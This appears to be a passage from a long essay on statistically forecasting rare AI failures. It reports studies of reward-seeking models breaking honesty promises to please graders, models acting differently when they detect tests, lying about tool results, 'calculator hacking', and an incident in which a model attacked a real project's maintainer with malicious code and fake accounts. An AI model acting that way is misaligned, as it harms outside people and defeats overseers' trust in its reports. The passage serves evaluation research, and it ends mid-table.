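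The models were poor at predicting their own changes. When asked whether training on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, they gave the right direction 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's better sets of forecasts. If models had privileged knowledge of themselves, they should have beaten an outsider like Claude. This result agrees with the earlier finding that models' statements about themselves mostly describe AI models in general. But the three models are much weaker than Claude, so the test can't show whether they lacked self-knowledge or forecasting skill.

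### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model according to a grader, an automatic process that scores its output. A model trained this way may come to do what users or developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both motives lead to the same actions as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the motives without waiting for them to conflict, by changing what the model believed and observing whether its behaviour changed to match.

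They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how AI models behaved, because the model might otherwise have imitated the behaviour. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If R₁ is how often the first copy used the style its grader supposedly rewarded, and R₂ is how often the second used that same style, the measure is

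Δ = log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but capable models sometimes recognised such a statement as a test and did what they thought the evaluators wanted. Changing only the model's belief about the grader didn't work either, because a model that aims to please users may change its behaviour on the reasoning that users probably like what the grader rewards. Making the grader and users want conflicting things rules out this explanation.

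To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, but 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change in belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by almost 70 in the late one. Over a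 set of 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more strongly in some than in others.

This experiment separates two goals by changing the agent's beliefs, whereas the CoinRun experiment changed the world by moving the coin. It therefore directly estimates how behaviour depends on the perceived rule, which is the θ(λ) that Lucas wanted economists to learn. That estimate is more useful to a forecaster than a label such as "honest". A log of the late version working under a grader that rewards honesty would contain few broken promises, and a model fitted to that log would not predict what the agent does when it comes to believe a different rule applies.

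The method's results apply only to the kind of task tested, and the documents for the two parties may differ in some way that favours one of them. In the early version, training on either set of documents also pushed the rate of broken promises well below where it had started, probably because the documents made the model think more about honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone.

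### When the account is wrong

The main danger of a structural model is that a wrong account of the agent's goals still gives precise predictions. Suppose the coding agent's watched sessions contain 1,000 risky database operations, and it asked for confirmation before 900 of them. If it wants to protect the data, it should go on asking about 90% of the time when nobody is watching, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%. If it wants the reviewer's approval and would otherwise ask only 10% of the time, the interval is 8% to 12%. Both intervals are narrow because they account only for the chance error in 900 out of 1,000, not for the possibility that the agent has the other motive.

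In the record, the agent asked about files less often when unwatched, so the reviewer's presence seems to matter to it. But it may skip asking about files because it can restore them, and still be careful with databases. An analyst who has already settled on either motive can make this evidence fit it.

A flexible model can be just as wrong, as the tree was about the second lottery. But a mistaken motive can reverse a prediction while sounding like an explanation, which makes people more likely to trust it. A sensible precaution is to fit several rival accounts and report their predictions side by side, here 90% and 10%. Averaging them to 50% would hide the difference and match neither account. The owner can then look for a practical test for which the predictions differ, such as the unwatched sessions with a fake database.

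Even a correctly identified motive may not be enough to predict what an agent does in a new situation. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval a reward-seeking model pursues is undefined when there is no grader. Some models may want approval for its own sake, while others may want it only to avoid being retrained or to gain influence later. These models behave alike under supervision, and the belief experiment wasn't designed to tell them apart. An owner who has established that the agent behaved well in the record to win its reviewer's approval still has to find out what it does without a reviewer.

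## What does a record without dangerous actions say about their frequency?

The coding agent never deleted a live database in 10,000 completed sessions. If every session had the same independent chance p of a deletion, the probability of no deletions would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is below 5% when p is above about 0.0003. The owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent deletes a live database in at most about 3 of every 10,000 such sessions. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper limit after n trials without a deletion is close to 3/n.

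The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But if the agent goes on to run a million sessions, the record is compatible with up to 300 deleted databases. Lower limits take many more sessions:

| Rate | Clean sessions needed to rule out a higher rate | Sessions needed to measure a rate of this size to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
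| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

The last column is longer because an accurate measurement takes about a hundred failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure of about 100 billion runs for a one-in-a-billion event.

Engineers call 99.999% reliability "five nines". Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a near-perfect benchmark score may not show whether a system has five nines or three, even though a system with three fails a hundred times as often. A benchmark with a thousand questions can't distinguish the two.

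Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a safety measure worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to stop making a certain security mistake in its code. A sample of 2,000 runs typically contained no mistakes, whether it was taken before or after this training, so the upper limit on the mistake's rate was 0.15% in both cases. It took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had made the mistake rarer.

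The owner's limit of 3 in 10,000 also depends on how the record was produced. If the sessions were 100 runs on each of 100 projects, and whether the agent deletes anything depends only on the project, the owner has only 100 independent trials and the limit rises to 3 in 100. If the software that scans the logs misses half of all deletions, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. The record contains only sessions that reviewers let finish, so the limit applies only to sessions like those.

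### Kinds of session that never came up

The rule of three holds even if the agent acts dangerously only in rare kinds of session, as long as nobody adjusted the agent in response to the record. If the agent deleted databases in some fixed set of situations that made up 0.4% of its work, an average of 40 in 10,000 sessions would fall in that set. The chance that none did is less than one in a trillion.

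But developers do adjust their agents. They run a set of test sessions, fix whatever goes wrong, and repeat until the set passes. The fixes may work only for the kinds of session in the set, so a clean final run is no evidence about other kinds. If the record came from such a process, the owner has to split the risk into a part from familiar kinds of session and a part from new ones.

The codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the share of future sessions that will be of a kind not on record. The estimate is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If 40 kinds appeared once among the 10,000 sessions, about 0.4% of future sessions will be of a new kind. The reasoning is that if each session in turn is compared with the other 9,999, exactly 40 of the 10,000 will be of a kind that doesn't appear among the others.

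If the owner knows nothing about how the agent behaves in new kinds of session, the worst case is a deletion in every one of them. The limit on the overall rate is then

99.6% × 0.03% + 0.4% × 100% ≈ 0.43%.

Over a million sessions, that is about 4,300 deletions, 4,000 of them in the new kinds of session. Another 90,000 sessions of the familiar kinds would lower the first term to 0.003%, but the total would still be 0.40%. To reduce the second term, the owner has to test new kinds of session or make the agent hand over to a person whenever a session doesn't match a known kind.

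Assuming a deletion in every new session is extremely pessimistic. If at most one in ten of them led to a deletion, the limit would be 0.07%, but nothing in the record supports the one-in-ten rate. The 0.4% share of new sessions is an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points if another 20 kinds appeared exactly twice. It also depends on how finely the owner divides sessions into kinds. Finally, it assumes that future work resembles past work, whereas under the owner's plan every session would be new.

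### Measuring how close a clean run came to failure

All these calculations count a session without a deletion as a zero, whether the chance of a deletion was one in ten or one in a billion. Someone who can run the agent can get more information by returning to a recorded moment and measuring that chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their forecasts on the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a specific input, sampled once, produces the behaviour. A model that nearly always refuses a harmful request may still comply once in 10,000 tries.

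Their aim is to forecast how risky the riskiest of n future queries will be from a test with far fewer queries, m. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of one specified answer from the model.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share S of test queries that score at least as high. For the third-highest score, S is about 3/m.
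4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The forecast score is ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back gives a probability of exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest values in large samples. The upper tail of many common distributions approaches a shape called the Gumbel distribution, in which log S falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

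For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and only 1% of queries reach 10⁻⁶. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent, ignoring its sign, from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks it by the same factor, to about 2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000. An exponent of 1.8 is a probability of about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest query in the test.

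The same line also gives the share of future queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce it.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models would give one specified harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.

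In a broader test, with samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

One specified answer is a crude measure, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted all those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

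Jones and colleagues also forecast power-seeking, avoiding shutdown, and a model copying itself elsewhere. For these, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives an example in which the model chooses whether it would rather "create new policies" or "analyze the existing policies". Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice, such as power-seeking, had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. But a developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In those cases, the advantage was much smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve method. They also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice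 questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as future ones. But attackers adapt their queries to a model's weaknesses, and users find new uses for it. Developers can reduce the mismatch by building tests from real past conversations, but these can't account for later changes in what people ask. The researchers also checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day.

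### When the test lacks the worst kind of input

Even without distribution shift, a forecast can be much too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million and usually gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts probably contains none of this kind, but ten billion prompts in deployment contain about a hundred. A forecast extrapolated from a line fitted to the test results would then leave out the failures these prompts cause.

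Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish this error from two others. Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the true tail can make it too high or too low, because a straight line overshoots if the scores level off and undershoots if they rise faster and faster. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, calls the usual overestimate "the safety-favorable direction", but a missing kind of input can outweigh it and leave the forecast too low.

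On real data, the forecasts underestimated the risk. The researchers took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven. In one sample for the smallest Qwen3 model, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

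A better forecasting method can't solve this when we can learn almost nothing about the risk on rare inputs from the risk on common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test scores, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

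This could make the model much riskier, because a forecast that is too low also becomes accurate if the model's risk on the test inputs rises. In one trial without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore lets an input influence the training only when this would lower that input's risk. The risk on other inputs can still rise, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. For this reason, the researchers measured the risk after every experiment.

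The first experiment tested the method on a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. Most of the prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% came from a much stronger attack. A test of 44 prompts therefore usually contained no strong attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to be safer reduced the risk about as much, but cut the error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and a rare kind of layout had many more traps than usual. The method cut the forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did just as well.

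The model in the password experiment could have lowered its risk score without becoming safer, because the score depended only on the first token of a reply and the password could come later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a version with 4 billion parameters. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained model never did. However, their first attempts at training on the toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. Gentler training avoided this and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

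This training makes the forecast more accurate only for kinds of input in the training set. The developer first needs a large set that includes the rare kinds, and then small tests on new tasks of the same kinds give better forecasts. The training doesn't reduce the 0.4% of the coding agent's sessions that are of a kind nobody has recorded.

### Sampling from a model altered to fail more often

Measuring a small elicitation probability by plain sampling is slow, but taking only a few samples can be misleading. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with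 74% of the requests.

Importance weights can make the measurement possible with far fewer samples. In off-policy evaluation, the analyst is limited to the policy that produced the logs, but someone with access to the model can choose where to sample. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes an earlier version of this idea, which samples more of the inputs likely to produce a certain output. Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and sample answers from an altered, less safe copy of the model. They count each harmful answer in proportion to its importance weight, which here is the original model's probability of that answer divided by the altered copy's.

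If the altered copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers. If the weights of those answers average 1/2,000, the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need an average of 10,000 answers to find one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. Strengthening this change produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven, so they look for a compromise, for instance by returning to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

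Because this method needs less computation, they could also measure how much the exact wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated rate of about 1 in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B, but its riskiest rewording had a rate of 28%. A very low rate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence that other phrasings are safe. However, rates measured on 30% of the reworded requests gave a good forecast of the highest rates among the other 70%.

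Yang and colleagues go further and retrain the altered copy's weights. They reward the copy for moving towards the event and penalise it for departing too far from the original model's probabilities. The reward doesn't require any observed failures. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command, they suggest rewarding the command alone, even though the agent won't have gained the permissions in some of the resulting runs.

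The tests used two small models and events as simple as a certain word appearing in the next 50 tokens. For events with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 runs gave an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed 92 million runs to do the same. Even counting the time spent training the copy, the method reduced computing time more than 800-fold. When the event required three words, the reduction was at most 35-fold, and for the more common combinations, training the copy took more computing time than it saved.

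They chose such simple events because they could calculate the true probabilities without waiting for the word to appear. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to the word. The sum of these probabilities up to the word's first appearance is an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears, so even runs without the word contribute to the estimate. The owner of the coding agent could use the same calculation for one exact deletion command, but it would not cover the many other ways the agent could destroy a database.

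### Failures that the altered copy doesn't make

The main danger of these methods is that the altered copy may fail differently from the original. Extrapolation, an alternative to reweighting, has the same problem. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix a model's token scores with those of a copy that lacks its tendency to refuse. They measure how often various mixtures comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the unmixed original. With up to 30 times fewer runs, this method matched plain sampling at identifying requests that the original complied with at least once in 100,000 runs.

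A reader's comment on their article describes how the method could fail. Suppose the altered copy often calls users "numbskull" but practically never "buffoon", whereas in a million replies the original says "numbskull" once and "buffoon" ten times. Mixing in more of the copy makes only "numbskull" more common. The extrapolated rate of insults is then one in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

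Reweighting has the same weakness, although its estimates are right on average whenever the altered copy can produce every failure that the original can. Suppose the copy says "buffoon" as rarely as the original, once in 100,000 replies. A sample of 1,000 replies then has a 99% chance of containing no "buffoon", and the estimate is again about 11 times too low. In the other 1% of cases, a single "buffoon" with a weight of 1 makes the estimate about 90 times too high. The usual sample shows no sign of the problem, because the weights of the failures that did appear can look even. Yang and colleagues also note that the observed weights can't prove that the copy covers failures nobody has seen.

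Reichherzer and colleagues measured the size of this error. They reversed the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities, and continued past the model as it was before safety training until failures were common. In their main example, 4.5 steps past that earlier model, 124 of 1,024 runs failed, or 12%. The token probabilities in the failed runs show how quickly the failure rate falls with each step back. If it fell fivefold per step, the rate in the safety-trained model, 5.5 steps back, would be about 1 in 58,000.

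Across 41 tests, 37 of these extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. The researchers also reweighted the same runs. On short pieces of code, which could fail in only one way, both approaches worked well. Longer functions could fail in several ways, and the accuracy of reweighting then depended on whether the altered model's failures included those of the model under test. These are five of the twelve tests on longer functions:

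| Share of the tested model's failures that the altered model also produced | Reweighted estimate, as a multiple of the counted rate | Extrapolated estimate, as a multiple of the counted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 1.21 |

Extrapolation was more robust than reweighting when the altered model produced few of the right failures, but in the third row it still gave only an eighth of the true rate. In the fourth row, its estimate was five times too high, while reweighting was nearly right. An evaluator can't tell which case applies, because calculating the first column requires examples of the failures that were too rare to collect. A large disagreement between the two estimates is a useful warning, but they could agree and both miss the same failure.

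An altered copy of the coding agent might delete databases with an obvious command, while the real agent is most likely to delete data through a migration script that drops a table as a side effect. Thousands of deletions by the copy would then give a precise estimate of the risk from obvious commands, but not of the risk from migration scripts. So it makes sense to alter the agent in several ways and compare how the copies fail.

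### Without access to the model's probabilities

An outside tester of a commercial model usually can't alter it or see its token probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study replies that go on far too long, using a method that needs only prompts and replies. They send a model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest replies, which sets a cut-off length. They vary those prompts to produce 900 more whose replies are at least that long, then raise the cut-off and repeat.

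Each stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the prompts in the last group produced replies that reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have produced only about one reply of that length. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

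The researchers generated the prompts as strings of tokens, using random numbers and a small language model. Using a different small model changed some of the estimates by up to a factor of 100, so Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. Reply length works because a reply of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. But if an agent leaves the database alone throughout a session, an outside tester has no such measure of how close it came to deleting it.

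An agent that acts badly only under conditions absent from the tests defeats all of these methods.

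## How well have forecasts made before deployment held up?

One way to make test conditions realistic is to copy them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used people's conversations with one version of ChatGPT to forecast how often the next version would misbehave.

The method, deployment simulation, tests one reply at a time. The researchers pick a user's message at random from past conversations and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply, and another language model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

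Off-policy evaluation reweights the old model's actions, whereas deployment simulation needs no weights because OpenAI can run the new model. Deployment simulation predicts only the next reply, so an early error can't lead to later ones. But it assumes that people will have much the same conversations with the new model as they had with the old one.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding sessions, conversations with attachments, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data, so the rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

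### Did the rates move as forecast?

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 cases where a behaviour's real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts had never made any of the models produce it, so they could not reveal a change. Across all 20 behaviours, including those without difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

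Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, though. When small changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. An evaluator can instead pick out the behaviours for which the forecast itself is a large change. For six behaviours, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's recorded rate by a factor of about two or more. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

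| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Stating that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Four of the rates moved in the forecast direction, and the forecast that lying about tools would triple was almost exact. The other two rates rose when the forecast was for a sharp fall. (The 92% comes from comparing simulated rates for both the old and the new model, which cancels any error that affects the two equally.)

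OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, while assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

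The simulation scored better than that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Without that behaviour, the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

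### Where the errors came from

To find the cause, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to GPT-5.4's own conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual).

The first factor is the error from using conversations that an older model helped produce. The second is the error from imperfect simulation, because the model and the conversations match real use and only the surrounding software differs. One factor can be too high while the other is too low, so they sometimes offset each other.

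Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the imperfect simulation must account for a factor of at least eight of the error in the calculator forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was sampling replies through different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

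This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, but they can't obtain conversations that haven't happened yet. However, the models were successive versions of one product, released within months of each other, so the conversations had little time to change. Even so, the typical behaviour's rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

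### Coding agents with simulated tools

A model can often write a chat reply from the conversation alone, but a coding agent's next turn may involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model work on the live systems could also cause the damage being forecast.

The researchers therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. To measure its realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, this judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network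 services. With all four, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This tests the simulated tools, but forecasting a new model is harder because the original session helps less when the new agent acts differently. The study also forecasts that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but it gives no rates from after the model's release to compare with the forecasts. The accuracy figures for new models therefore all come from chat.

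The owner of the coding agent can use this approach to test next week's version, by replaying the recorded sessions with the new version and counting the overwrites. The approach is less suited to the plan to remove the reviewer, because a replay that keeps the recorded history can't produce an unwatched session with credentials.

### Forecasts by outsiders

Only developers have access to recent private conversations, so the researchers tested how well an outside auditor could do by repeating the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people held with much older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9% of cases, the forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

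Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to detect without it. For those kinds, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Old public chats can therefore give a rough forecast of how an ordinary chatbot will behave, but nobody has shown that they can do the same for agents.

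### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Sampling more of the risky conversations and reweighting them could make rarer events measurable, but this doesn't help if the danger comes with a new tool or ability that was not used in old conversations.

Finding new kinds of misbehaviour requires a search as well as a large sample. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 conversations and found no new kind. They assumed the search would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of conversations would appear 20 times on average in this sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

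The calculation does not test whether the search catches everything that appears ten times. The only evidence that it does is the case of calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and which a search of simulated conversations would have found before release. But the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran this check.

### When every test looks like a test

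Another advantage of deployment simulation is that its conversations look real. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a record made up of recognisable tests does not cover the conditions that matter, however varied the tasks.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

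Suppose an agent behaves differently when it detects a test. If it detects 98.9% of tests, about 110 of 10,000 test sessions will look real to it. If it misbehaves in none of those 110, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2.7% on its rate of misbehaviour in sessions that look real. The bound would be 0.03% if all 10,000 had looked real. If the agent detects every test, the tests give no bound on that rate.

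A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. According to the models used to monitor its reasoning, these thoughts were also more likely to influence its actions in the alignment tests than in real conversations. But this assessment is based on written reasoning and doesn't show what the model would have done without signs that it was being tested.

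### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

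The testers had in effect forecast that models with alignment training would not manipulate people even if they weren't told to avoid it, and this was wrong. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for these models. A configuration error also left the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme attempts.

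AISI's researchers then replayed the incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some replays, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

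With about four edits, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and it attacked in every replay even with all 16 edits. A forecaster who relied on its answers would have predicted that it would stop. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

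Five of the six other models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

Only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm to real people. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for answering no. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.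 They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they couldn't test this because they had no details of the training.

### The same conduct in 100 other scenarios

One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated security exercises, in each of which a model could attack someone outside the exercise. Eight models took part:

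| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
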